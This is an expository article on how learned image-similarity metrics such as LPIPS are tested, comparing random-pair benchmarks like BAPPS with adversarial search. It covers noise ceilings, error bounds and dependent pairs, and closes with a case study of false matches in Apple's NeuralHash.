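# Testing a learned similarity metric: random pairs versus adversarial search

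## Learned metrics, human judges and the two ways of testing them

A similarity metric is a function that takes two items, such as two photographs, and returns a number for how alike they are. For some kinds of data, a programmer can write the function directly. For example, a function can compare two strings of bits by counting the positions where they differ. After decades of attempts, nobody has a formula for how alike two images look to a person, which is the similarity that matters for images. Engineers therefore usually use a learned metric, which they make by collecting human judgments of similarity and training a function until its output roughly matches them. They want it to match the intended metric, the relation people apply when they judge similarity, which anyone can access only through those judgments.

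Learned metrics have several uses, including ranking, retrieval and matching. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to rewrite text prompts over ten rounds to bring an image generator's output close to a target picture, and then to rank the ten results. A useful metric should put the results in the same order. For retrieval, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, searched 1.7 million photographs for the nearest neighbours of a query image. In matching, a face-verification system accepts two photographs as the same person when the distance between them falls below a threshold.

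Developers also use metrics as training objectives. They measure how far a generator's output is from its target and adjust the generator to reduce that distance, so the metric affects which images the generator produces. Trinh and colleagues warn that users who follow the score may make changes that improve it while the picture moves away from the target, which is a mild version of the danger in training a generator this way. The same arrangement is used outside image comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had no written reward function for the behaviour they wanted, so they trained software agents from people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour.

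### Why people can judge what they cannot define

People need about three seconds to decide which of two distorted image patches is closer to an original, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, found when they collected such decisions in bulk. Writing down the rule behind the decisions is another matter. Earlier studies of how people perceive materials mostly worked from short lists of properties that the researchers had picked by hand. Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025), in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, went the other way: they gathered 1.87 million choices about photographs of materials and fitted a model to recover whatever dimensions would explain them. It needed 36. Texture and colour were among them, as expected, but so were "crystalline" and "spongy", which had not featured in the earlier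 research. (The dimensions describe the choices. Whether they also describe what goes on in anybody's head is a further question.)

Human similarity judgments also depend on context. Schmidt and colleagues found that people treat chrome as similar to moonstone when the alternative is paper, but as dissimilar when the alternative is tin. So there may be no single similarity score for chrome and moonstone that a metric could recover.

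Human judgments of similarity also don't have to behave like distances. A mathematical distance is symmetric, d(a,b) = d(b,a), and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(a,b) + d(b,c) ≥ d(a,c). Tversky (1977) reported in *Features of Similarity* that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. As an example against the triangle inequality, he noted that Jamaica is similar to Cuba (they are neighbours) and Cuba is similar to Russia (they were political allies), but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike. He conceded that such examples do not strictly refute the inequality, but he considered the asymmetry real. The word "metric" is therefore used loosely here, since a learned metric need not satisfy these axioms and the intended one quite possibly doesn't.

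### How judges give their verdicts

A judge is a person whose verdict on a pair or a triplet counts as evidence of the intended metric. Wang and colleagues point out that people find it hard to score pairs consistently, so most researchers ask judges for comparisons instead.

Human judges are most often asked which of two items is closer to a reference. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 answers to this question. They were concerned that people could consciously choose which aspect of similarity to attend to, so they also collected 28,800 judgments of whether two patches were the same or different. Each patch was shown for one second, with a quarter-second gap between them. This second question has a correct answer, so the judgments depend less on personal taste.

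In the odd-one-out task a judge sees three items and picks the one that belongs least. The experimenters in *From photos to sketches* deliberately suggested no strategy, and left participants to use whatever information seemed relevant. An odd-one-out vote is about three items and a metric scores two, but the conversion is easy. If a judge throws out item 3, then items 1 and 2 are more alike than either of the other pairs. Wang and colleagues turn this into a probability,

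$$P(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(\bar s_m/\tau)},$$

where s_ij is the metric's similarity for the two items left once k is gone, the sum in the denominator runs over the three possible choices with each s̄_m defined in the same way, and τ sets how sharply the probabilities follow the scores. Training then adjusts the metric until these probabilities fit the votes. Rating scales and tasks in which people arrange many items by similarity also exist, and Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, test against both.

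Human judges disagree substantially. Schmidt and colleagues collected 60 judgments on each of 1,200 triplets and calculated that no model of the pooled participants could predict more than about 74% of individual choices, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (Underwood, Bosch and colleagues, 2026), the judges were three researchers experienced with satellite and aerial imagery. On one set of sharpened aerial photographs, all three agreed only 55% of the time.

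### How LPIPS is built

The usual example of a learned metric is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced. It begins with a neural network already trained for another purpose, typically sorting photographs into categories. The network processes an image in layers. Each layer is a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers, one per "channel". Each channel responds to some pattern in the image.

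To compare a reference x with a distorted version x₀, the program runs both through the network and rescales the list at every position to length one. It subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and squares and adds. Then it averages over positions and sums over layers:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

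Here ŷ stands for the rescaled lists, H and W for the height and width of a layer's grid, and w_l for the channel weights in layer l.

In the simplest version, the network itself stays frozen and human choices affect only those weights, of which there are 1,472 when the base network is VGG. For each training triplet, the formula gives two distances, one per candidate. A small auxiliary network converts them into a predicted probability ĥ, and training lowers the loss −h log ĥ − (1−h) log(1−ĥ), where h records which candidate the judges chose (0.5 if they split). Training resets any negative weight to zero, since a larger difference in a feature should not reduce the distance between two images.

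LPIPS gives the same distance whichever image comes first, so it cannot reproduce an asymmetry of the kind Tversky described, if people have one for images. In the version built on AlexNet, about half the channel weights were exactly zero after training. A change that affects only those channels adds nothing to the distance, even if a person would easily see it.

LPIPS is still the baseline for new metrics, of which there are many. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) proposes a probabilistic metric that is easier to inspect, and argues that LPIPS's features carry invariances from their original training, some of which may not match subtle changes that people perceive. Trinh and colleagues keep LPIPS and refit only the weights that combine its layers. Wang and colleagues' metric, TPIPS, takes a text prompt that names the aspect to compare, such as pose or lighting. Muttenthaler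 and colleagues fit a "teacher" model to human odd-one-out choices, use it to label a much larger set of triplets, and train other vision models on the results. Most of the training labels therefore come from a model of human judgment. Underwood and colleagues built RSPD for satellite and aerial images without fitting it to human preferences, and used people's judgments only to test it. On sharpened satellite images, LPIPS agreed with their human judges only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

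### Disagreement and its two directions

A disagreement is a pair or triplet on which the metric differs from the judges by more than judge noise explains. If the metric rates candidate B as closer but three out of five judges prefer A, that is only weak evidence that the metric is wrong, whereas if fifty out of fifty prefer A, the metric is wrong.

A learned metric can be too sensitive, giving a large distance for a change people do not see, or too invariant, giving a small distance for a change they do see. The distinction comes from work on image classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues compare a network with an "oracle", such as a human. The network is too sensitive if altering an image changes its answer but not the oracle's, and too invariant if the alteration changes the oracle's answer but not the network's output.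 Excess sensitivity was already well known by then. To demonstrate excess invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues constructed visibly different images to which a competitive classifier assigned identical probabilities over all 1,000 of its categories.

This partly carries over to a metric like LPIPS, which uses a network's inner layers rather than its final output. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which Feather and colleagues synthesised images to match a network's activations for a real image at one chosen layer. People could still recognise some of the images matched at early layers, but those matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people named them at close to chance. LPIPS adds up differences from early and late layers, so a change has to escape all of them to go undetected, which is harder than escaping one.

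Satellite images provide more direct evidence. Underwood and colleagues took 100 scenes and degraded each in five steps, one kind of damage at a time. For contrast change, copied texture and inserted objects, the scores from LPIPS and DreamSim, a 2023 metric trained on human judgments of synthetic images, stayed nearly flat over the milder steps and changed clearly only when the damage was extreme. That looks like excess invariance, but it isn't proof, because the researchers set the steps by a formula or by the size of the inserted object, and no judge confirmed that the mild ones were visible.

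Correcting one kind of error can make the other worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences against excess sensitivity made classifiers worse at noticing small changes that, according to human labellers, turned the image into a different class. A tester who checks for only one kind of error may therefore choose the worse metric. If the metric rates A as closer to the reference in a triplet and people choose B, the metric may have overrated the change in B or underrated the change in A, and you cannot tell which from the triplet alone.

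### A metric that is right on all the data and wrong

Suppose every item has just two properties, a shape value s and a colour value c, both between 0 and 1. People care about shape, so the intended distance between two items is |s − s′|, but training has produced a metric that measures colour, |c − c′|. Suppose also that shape and colour are equal in all the data collected, so the items are (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.9, 0.9) and so on.

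The learned and intended distances are identical on every pair of collected items, but they can differ on other pairs. Between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), the learned distance is 0.7 and the intended distance is 0, which is excess sensitivity. Between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2), the learned distance is 0 and the intended distance is 0.7, so the same metric also shows excess invariance.

Colour is not the only wrong answer that fits the collected data. Any function of the form |w(s − s′) + (1 − w)(c − c′)| fits it perfectly, for any w, because s − s′ and c − c′ are equal throughout that data. On the pair (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), the function gives 0.7 × |1 − w|, which can be any value from zero upwards, and more data of the same kind will not narrow that range.

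In practice, w depends on what is easiest to learn during training. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran nearly this experiment with classifiers. They trained networks on simple figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label equally well, then tested them on images where the cues conflicted. Across three kinds of network and ten random starts, the networks overwhelmingly learned colour, and two of the three kinds scored no better than chance on shape. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varies how reliably texture matches the class during training. In one four-class test, accuracy on images with conflicting cues was 0.814 when texture had matched the class a quarter of the time in training, and 0.026 when it had always matched. Both papers study classifiers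 rather than metrics, but the gap in the training data is the same.

### The two tests

In random-pair testing, the tester chooses a test distribution, draws pairs or triplets from it that were not used in training, has people judge them, and counts how often the metric matches their judgments. Zhang and colleagues tested LPIPS this way, using patches cut from random places in photographs and randomly chosen distortions. The count estimates the disagreement rate, which is the probability that the metric and people disagree on a pair from that distribution. An advantage of this method is that the tester needs no theory of where the metric might fail. But the colour metric above, tested on random pairs of collected items, gets a perfect score however many pairs the tester draws.

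In adversarial search, the tester uses the metric to choose or construct pairs that make disagreement with human judges as likely or as large as possible, and then collects the judgements. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) synthesises targeted changes to an image from a model's own sensitivities and measures how well people can detect them. In its tests, early layers of VGG matched people better than a network trained directly on human ratings of image quality. Another approach, for which *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) cites Wang and Simoncelli (2008) and Golan and colleagues (2020), looks for inputs on which two models disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. Maximum-differentiation (MAD) competition belongs to this family. With the colour metric, a search that holds shape fixed and varies colour needs only one pair to find a disagreement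 with the judges, but a search limited to items whose shape and colour are equal will never find one. Even a successful search doesn't show how often such pairs occur in use.

So a metric can pass either test and still be measuring the wrong thing. What does passing each one entitle us to believe?

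## How random-pair testing works and what its score guarantees

The best-known random-pair test of image metrics is BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), a dataset of human judgments that Zhang and colleagues used to train and test LPIPS. Researchers were still scoring new metrics on it in 2026.

### Drawing, judging and scoring

Every test item in the main part of BAPPS is a triplet made up of a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two altered copies of it. For some triplets, a program picks a patch at random and alters it twice, choosing from 20 basic distortions (such as blur, noise and colour shifts), 308 combinations of them, and 96 small neural networks that Zhang and colleagues trained briefly so that they would leave typical artefacts. For the others, the two copies come from real software for enlarging images, inserting frames into video, sharpening blurred video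 or colouring black-and-white photographs. Small patches help because the space of whole images is too large to cover with judgments. They also contain less recognisable content, so judges have fewer reasons to compare different things.

The 151,400 training triplets received two judgments each and the 36,300 test triplets five each, for a total of about 484,000. For the artificial distortions, the test patches come from a different photograph collection than the training patches. Similarly, ISO/IEC (2021) bars anyone whose data helped to develop or tune a biometric system, such as fingerprint or face recognition, from being a subject in its tests. The BAPPS judges worked online and unsupervised, so Zhang and colleagues mixed in cases with an obvious answer. About 90% of the judges got at least 14 of 15 right.

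To score a metric, the tester uses it to compute the distance from the original to each copy and treats the closer copy as the metric's pick. The metric's score for that comparison is the share of judges who made the same pick. Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, call the share who chose the second copy J, so a metric scores J for picking that copy and 1 − J for picking the first. If four of five judges chose the second copy and the metric does too, it scores 0.8. The result for the whole test is the average of these scores, and guessing scores 50%.

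### The noise ceiling

No metric can earn 100% on triplets that divide the judges, so a score means little until the tester knows the noise ceiling, the best score that the judges' disagreement allows. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer one copy. A metric that always picks the majority's choice earns max(p, 1−p). A person does worse, because a person sides with the minority some of the time. Two people who each prefer the first copy with probability p agree with probability

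$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

With p = 0.8, the majority pick scores 80% and a typical person scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. Zhang and colleagues use the typical person's score, p² + (1 − p)², as their human reference. It is 73.9% over their six test sets, with 82.6% over the two sets of artificial distortions and 69.5% over the four from real software. A good metric can beat this reference but not the majority pick, which Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, put at 79.7% for BAPPS.

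Both numbers are too generous, because p is itself an estimate from five votes. If you draw two votes at random from the same five, allowing repeats, then one time in five you draw the same vote twice, and a vote always agrees with itself. Let a be the rate at which two different judges agree. Then 0.739 = 0.2 + 0.8a, so a is about 0.67. The majority formula has a similar problem. If people had no preference at all and tossed coins, the larger camp among five would still average 69% of the votes, although the true ceiling would be 50%. So the real ceiling for BAPPS lies somewhere below 79.7%, and five votes per triplet are too few to pin it down. (Schmidt and colleagues, with 60 judgments per triplet of materials, had much less of this trouble.)

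### What metrics score

The versions of LPIPS that Zhang and colleagues trained score between 69.2% and 70.2% over the six sets. SSIM, a 2004 formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, scores 63.1%. LPIPS looks like a slightly worse judge than a person when compared with the 73.9% for people, but when compared with the corrected 67%, it predicts a judge's choice slightly better than another judge would. A fixed function has an advantage in this second comparison because it has no lapses of attention and only has to match the majority's choices.

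Scores on BAPPS have hardly moved since. In September 2026 Zhao and colleagues published results for a range of metrics, along with their own model. The model treats each image as a spread of noisy perceptions and predicts how often people will choose each copy. They also used two other collections. PieAPP (also the name of a metric) contains distorted images with up to 40 votes per triplet, and NIGHTS contains computer-generated variations on a scene, with one settled answer per triplet.

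| Metric | BAPPS | PieAPP | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' model (2026) | 68.8% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
| MILO (2025) | 63.4% | 61.6% | 62.1% |
| DreamSim (2023) | 68.3% | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| DISTS (2020) | 67.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| LPIPS (2018) | 66.2% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| SSIM (2004) | 64.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| Majority pick | 79.7% | 76.6% | 100% |

On BAPPS, everything in the table from a 2004 formula to a 2026 model fits within about five and a half points, and MILO, a metric from 2025, comes in below SSIM. On NIGHTS the same metrics spread over more than 33 points. (DreamSim has an advantage there, because its developers built NIGHTS to train it.)

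Small gaps on BAPPS also depend on who runs the evaluation. Wang and colleagues measured 68.4% for LPIPS and 68.3% for DreamSim, so a two-point lead reported in one paper nearly disappears in another. Their own metric, TPIPS, scored 67.3% on BAPPS and 94.0% on NIGHTS without training on either.

Wang and colleagues also built a newer and harder set with about a million odd-one-out votes, most of them about one named aspect of the images. Guessing would match a judge's vote 33.3% of the time. LPIPS matches it 46.2% of the time, DreamSim 50.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.4% and TPIPS about 65%. The paper reports that people agree with each other 67.5% of the time, but this figure too comes from drawing two votes from a pool of at most five, where the same vote can be drawn twice. Without those repeats, the rate falls to about 59%, so TPIPS agrees with a judge more often than a typical person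 does, and Gemini about as often.

A tester can also raise the highest achievable score by removing the hard cases. *AlignFace* (2026), which collects judgments of which face looks more like a reference, drops triplets on which the judges split between 30–70 and 70–30. The resulting scores are less noisy, but they cover only clear cases and aren't comparable with scores from an unfiltered set. ISO/IEC permit exclusions only under criteria that the tester has set and documented beforehand, and require a count of the exclusions.

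A human ceiling can mislead even without any filtering. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the human ceiling for BAPPS as 83%. That figure is right for the artificial distortions, but the human reference for the outputs of real software is 69%, so a metric that scored 69% on those outputs would match it.

### What a run without failures proves

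An average like 69% mixes real errors with judge noise, and many users of a metric want something firmer: an upper limit on how often it is plainly wrong. Suppose the tester draws n independent pairs, collects enough votes on each for a clear verdict, and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were ε, a run that clean would have probability (1−ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-\varepsilon)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0\;\Rightarrow\;\varepsilon\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

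because ln(1−ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. So 3,000 clean pairs put the rate at no more than 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher than that, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would turn up a disagreement. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators require it when trials have found no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. But the rule assumes that any cases that occurred would have been detected, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

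People judge whether a similarity metric has failed, and they make mistakes. In the same-or-different part of BAPPS, Zhang and colleagues included many identical pairs as a check, and their figures imply that people called at least 12% of them different. If judges err that often and independently, a majority of five will still be wrong on 1.4% of identical pairs, or about 43 in 3,000, so even a perfect metric will appear to fail on some pairs. With 15 judges per pair, the expected number of wrong majorities in 3,000 pairs drops below one.

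If a test turns up real disagreements, the tester can estimate their rate as well as bound it. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of disagreements. With 30 of them, the true rate is within about 30% of the estimate, at 90% confidence, which biometric testers call the rule of 30.

The same arithmetic shows that a random test is likely to miss failures that are rare relative to its size. Suppose the metric fails badly in a region that makes up one millionth of the test distribution. The chance that at least one of n draws lands in that region is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3 million draws. A test the size of BAPPS, with 36,300 triplets, would have a 3.6% chance.

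Collecting five judgments on each of three million triplets would take 12,500 hours at the three seconds per answer that Zhang and colleagues measured. At the $10 an hour that Wang and colleagues aimed to pay, that would cost $125,000, which a large company could afford. For a region that holds one billionth, the cost rises to $125 million. The tester would also have to distinguish a single hit, one odd triplet among millions, from judge noise.

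### The bound belongs to the test distribution

The rate ε in the bound applies only to pairs drawn the way the tester drew them. With 3 million clean pairs, the colour metric from the earlier example could have a bound of one in a million, but that bound would cover only items whose shape and colour are equal.

BAPPS contains a real case of this, though a mild one. Zhang and colleagues took AlexNet, an image classifier, and trained all of its weights on judgments of the artificial distortions. Its score on new distortions of the same kinds rose from 76.8% to 80.6%. On the outputs of real software it fell from 65.0% to 64.3%. Someone who tested only on distortions would have seen a clear improvement in a metric that had become slightly worse at its actual job. (The two other networks improved a little on real software, but by less than when Zhang and colleagues left the network alone and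 adjusted only the channel weights.)

Biometric testers state the limits of their error rates in the definitions. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide by Mansfield and Wayman, defines the false match rate as the probability that a sample matches the stored template of a randomly selected other person, excluding identical twins. A system can therefore have a false match rate of one in a million and still accept every twin. The impostors in the test are "zero-effort", meaning they present their own face or finger without imitating anyone. The rate also does not apply to inputs selected because the metric scores them well, since the selection changes the distribution.

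### A thousand items and 499,500 pairs

The rule of three also assumes that the pairs are independent, but errors on pairs that share a photograph can be linked. For example, 1,000 photographs make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and if the metric represents one photograph badly, it may be wrong on all 999 pairs that contain it. Testers are still tempted to use every pair, because doing so takes almost no extra work when they already know who is in each photograph.

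Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of an error rate estimated from all pairs of G people. With one photograph per person it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat e)=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\mathrm{Var}(Y_{12})+\frac{4(G-2)}{G(G-1)}\mathrm{Cov}(Y_{12},Y_{13}),$$

where Y₁₂ is 1 if the metric errs on photographs 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. The covariance measures how far errors on two pairs go together when the pairs share a photograph. The first term shrinks with the number of pairs, the second only with the number of people. Take G = 1,000. If errors on pairs with a shared photograph have a correlation of just 0.01, the 499,500 pairs are worth about 24,000 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 2,500. The worst case is 500, half the number of people, and Fogliato and colleagues build that floor into the confidence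 interval they recommend.

For a clean run, the 500 comes from splitting the 1,000 photographs into 500 pairs that share no photograph. These pairs are independent, so if all of them are clean, the rule of three gives a disagreement rate of at most 3/500, or 0.6%. The remaining 499,000 pairs may not lower this limit. Suppose the metric fails on every pair that includes a certain kind of photograph, and 0.3% of photographs are of that kind. The disagreement rate is then about 0.6%, but a sample of 1,000 photographs has a 5% chance of containing none of that kind and coming out clean. A tester who used 499,500 in the rule of three would get a limit of 0.0006%, a thousand times too low.

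Ignoring this dependence can also make comparisons between metrics misleading. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two equally accurate face matchers on 50 people with five images each. A tester using confidence intervals that ignored the dependence would have wrongly concluded that one matcher was worse. As the number of people grew from 5 to 100, those intervals contained the true rate less often, because the covariance term came to dominate.

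ISO/IEC warn that the rule of three and the rule of 30 both overstate confidence in biometric tests, where several comparisons can come from the same person. For example, ten comparisons from each of 100 people give less certainty than one comparison from each of 1,000 people.

Judgments cluster by scene and by judge, just as they do by face. One part of Wang and colleagues' evaluation covers software that renders a scene from a new viewpoint. Its 180 triplets come from only six scenes, so results for a seventh scene are very uncertain. The thousands of overall face-similarity judgments in *AlignFace* come from 78 people.

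### Few random pairs are close calls

Two photographs drawn at random from a large collection usually have little in common. The metric puts them far apart and people agree, so the tester learns almost nothing about the cases that matter, which lie near whatever threshold the metric's user applies. Wang and colleagues report that random draws typically gave them triplets with one obvious outlier, or images too different to compare, so they generated variations on a common description instead. This produces many hard cases, but the resulting score doesn't show how often hard cases occur in an ordinary collection.

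Sampling by distance band gets the hard cases without losing the frequencies. Only the judgments are expensive, and the metric itself can score millions of pairs for very little. The tester sorts these pairs into bands by their learned distance, has people judge a fixed number from each band, and weights each band's disagreement rate r_b by the band's share W_b of all pairs:

$$r=\sum_b W_b\,r_b.$$

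Suppose a photo library treats two pictures as duplicates when their distance is below 0.30, and only 0.1% of random pairs have a distance below 0.35. A plain random test of 6,000 pairs would include about six of those. The tester instead has people judge 3,000 pairs from below 0.35 and 3,000 from above, with these (invented) results:

| Distance | Share of all pairs | Judged | Disagreements | Rate in band | Contribution to overall rate |
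|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 600 | 20%, give or take 1.4 points | 0.02% |
| Above 0.35 | 99.9% | 3,000 | 0 | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |

The overall disagreement rate is between about 0.02% and 0.12%, but the metric is wrong on a fifth of the pairs near the threshold. The plain test would probably have found at most two disagreements, giving the tester little reason to suspect a problem there. For triplets, the tester can form the bands from the gap between the two distances. The same weighting works for pairs chosen in other ways if the tester knows how likely each pair was to be chosen.

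Dividing pairs into bands does not help with pairs that the metric has badly misplaced. If two pictures look identical to people but the metric puts them at a distance of 0.9, they fall in the upper band with 99.9% of pairs. The tester is half as likely to draw them as in the plain test, because half the judgments are used on pairs near the threshold. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty in the example comes from the upper band.

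### How common failure is

A random test estimates how common failures are, which a search cannot do. Suppose a search finds 50 pairs that the photo library wrongly treats as duplicates. The library might contain 60 such pairs or 60 million, and the 50 don't indicate which, because the search was designed to find failures. Random sampling does not favour failures, so the failure rate in the sample reflects the rate in the library.

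If the library compares a million pairs a day, the limit of 0.12% means at most about 1,200 wrong decisions a day, and the owner can decide whether that is acceptable. The calculation holds only if the library's pairs come from the distribution that the tester sampled.

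## What large random tests of image and biometric matching missed

In August 2021 Apple published an error calculation of this kind for NeuralHash, a learned metric that uses a neural network to reduce an image to a 96-bit code. Two images with the same code count as copies, even if one has been resized, cropped or re-encoded. Apple planned to compare photographs that customers uploaded to its online storage with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. A false match could put an innocent person under suspicion.

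### Three false matches in 100 million

Apple (2021) compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the database and found three false matches, which people confirmed by eye. It found none in a second set of about 500,000 images of adult pornography. Apple then assumed a higher rate than it had measured, one false match per million photographs, and planned to take no action on an account until 30 of its photographs matched. On that basis, it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at below one in a trillion.

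Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains where the 30 comes from. Apple took the assumed error rate and a photo library larger than any customer's, and solved for the threshold. If errors fall on photographs independently, the number of false matches in a library of N photographs follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = N/1,000,000, and

$$P(\text{30 or more})=\sum_{k\ge 30}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

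This reaches one in a trillion at a λ of about 5.8, or a library of 5.8 million photographs. The margin looks very large for an ordinary library.

By the rule of three, finding no false matches in 500,000 images supports an upper limit of only six per million, which is worse than Apple's "worst case". The larger test supports Apple's assumption, but only for photographs like those tested, which Apple did not describe. NeuralHash's false-match rate may differ between kinds of image, even if it was designed for images in general. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* raised this objection at the time, and added that the result depends on the size of the database, which Apple had not given.

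An invented example shows how much this could matter. Let 1% of accounts, all of the same size as the rest, hold only photographs of a kind on which NeuralHash errs once in 10,000, and let it make no errors on anything else. The average is then one in a million, exactly as Apple assumed. But an account with 100,000 photographs of the bad kind can expect ten false matches, and its chance of reaching 30 is about one in four million. That is 250,000 times the promised figure. (Apple also planned a check with a second, independent hash and then a human review, so a flagged account would not have led straight to a report.)

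### Unaltered photographs of faces

An early outside test gave little sign that any kind of image was especially prone to false matches. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow ran NeuralHash on 1.43 million images from ImageNet, a public research collection. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports two false matches, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm. The images form about a trillion pairs (Dwyer's figure of two trillion counts each pair twice), so the rate was about one in 500 billion pairs. Apple's rate is per photograph, so comparing the two means dividing Apple's rate by the number of images in the database. The rates agree if the database held about 15,000 images.

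In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, tested different kinds of image separately. They took 202,599 images without people, the same number of celebrity photographs showing faces, and four blurred versions of the celebrity set. They did not alter any image to force a match. Each set makes

$$\frac{202{,}599\times 202{,}598}{2}\approx 2.05\times 10^{10}$$

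pairs, and the false matches came out as follows.

| Set of 202,599 images | False matches | Images before the first one | Rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | none found | none found |
| Faces | 12 | about 70,000 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | about 38,000 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Blur on the face only | 6 | about 70,000 | 1 in 3.4 billion |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | about 6,200 | 1 in 160 million |
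| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | about 3,100 | 1 in 76 million |

(The rates for medium and heavy blur are approximate, because three or more images sometimes shared a code.)

Unblurred faces produced false matches about 300 times as often as ImageNet did. Images without people produced none in 20 billion pairs, which is unsurprising because a set of that size should contain only 0.04 false matches at ImageNet's rate. A tester who happened to choose that set would have reported no false matches.

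Faces also matched far more often than the length of the code suggests. With an ideal 96-bit code, two different images match with probability 2⁻⁹⁶. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so the first match should take about 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion. With faces, it took 2¹⁶·¹, or about 70,000. An ideal code of about 31 bits would give the same match rate of one in 1.7 billion.

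The lost bits come partly from imbalance. In an ideal code every bit is 1 for half of all images. On images without people, NeuralHash came close to this, and each bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. If bit i is 1 in a share pᵢ of the images and the bits are independent, two codes agree with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{96}\left(p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\right).$$

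For faces, this lowers the number of images expected before the first match only to 2⁴³·⁵. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from bits that vary together, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found many more such bits on faces than on images without people.

Apple reproduced all of the researchers' NeuralHash results. It had withdrawn its scanning plan after public criticism, but the network stayed on its devices. A newer version appeared on Macs around the end of 2023. It gave 12 false matches on faces again, none on images without people, and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred faces.

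None of this shows that Apple's three in 100 million was wrong, because Apple tested against the real database of abuse images, not a collection of celebrity photographs. If the database consisted instead of D pictures resembling the celebrity photographs, a new photograph of that type would falsely match one of them with a probability of about D in 1.7 billion, which exceeds Apple's assumed one in a million once D passes about 1,700. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to abuse images to help with an independent test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. So the false-match rate for a library full of family portraits, compared with the real database, is still not public.

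Their headline "false positive rate" of 0.01% for faces is the share of images that falsely match at least one other image in the set. Unlike a rate per pair, this share rises with the size of the set, and they project 5.5% for 100 million faces.

The difference matters for PhotoDNA, an older Microsoft hash that many companies use, which relies on hand-designed image processing. A 2023 European Commission report put its false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to testimony by one of PhotoDNA's creators, who didn't explain there how he arrived at it. On the same faces, they found one false match at a strict threshold and 32 at a looser one. If the official figure refers to pairs, one false match in 20.5 billion pairs is compatible with it, but 32 are not. Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold it uses.

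### The metric chose the pairs

At three seconds a pair, a person would need about 1,950 years to judge all 20.5 billion pairs of faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead computed a NeuralHash code for every image and inspected only the images whose codes matched. The unblurred faces produced fewer than 1,600 matches. They counted doubtful cases as correct matches. Dwyer and Apple's staff also inspected matches rather than random pairs. Dwyer looked through 595 matches from ImageNet and found two false ones.

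These tests were therefore searches, although nobody optimised anything. Unlike most searches, they also show how common false matches are. A false match has identical codes by definition, so a list of all pairs with identical codes contains every false match in the collection. The testers judged every pair in the lowest distance band and none above it. The count is complete for that collection, but it is unclear how closely the collection resembles the images the metric will be used on.

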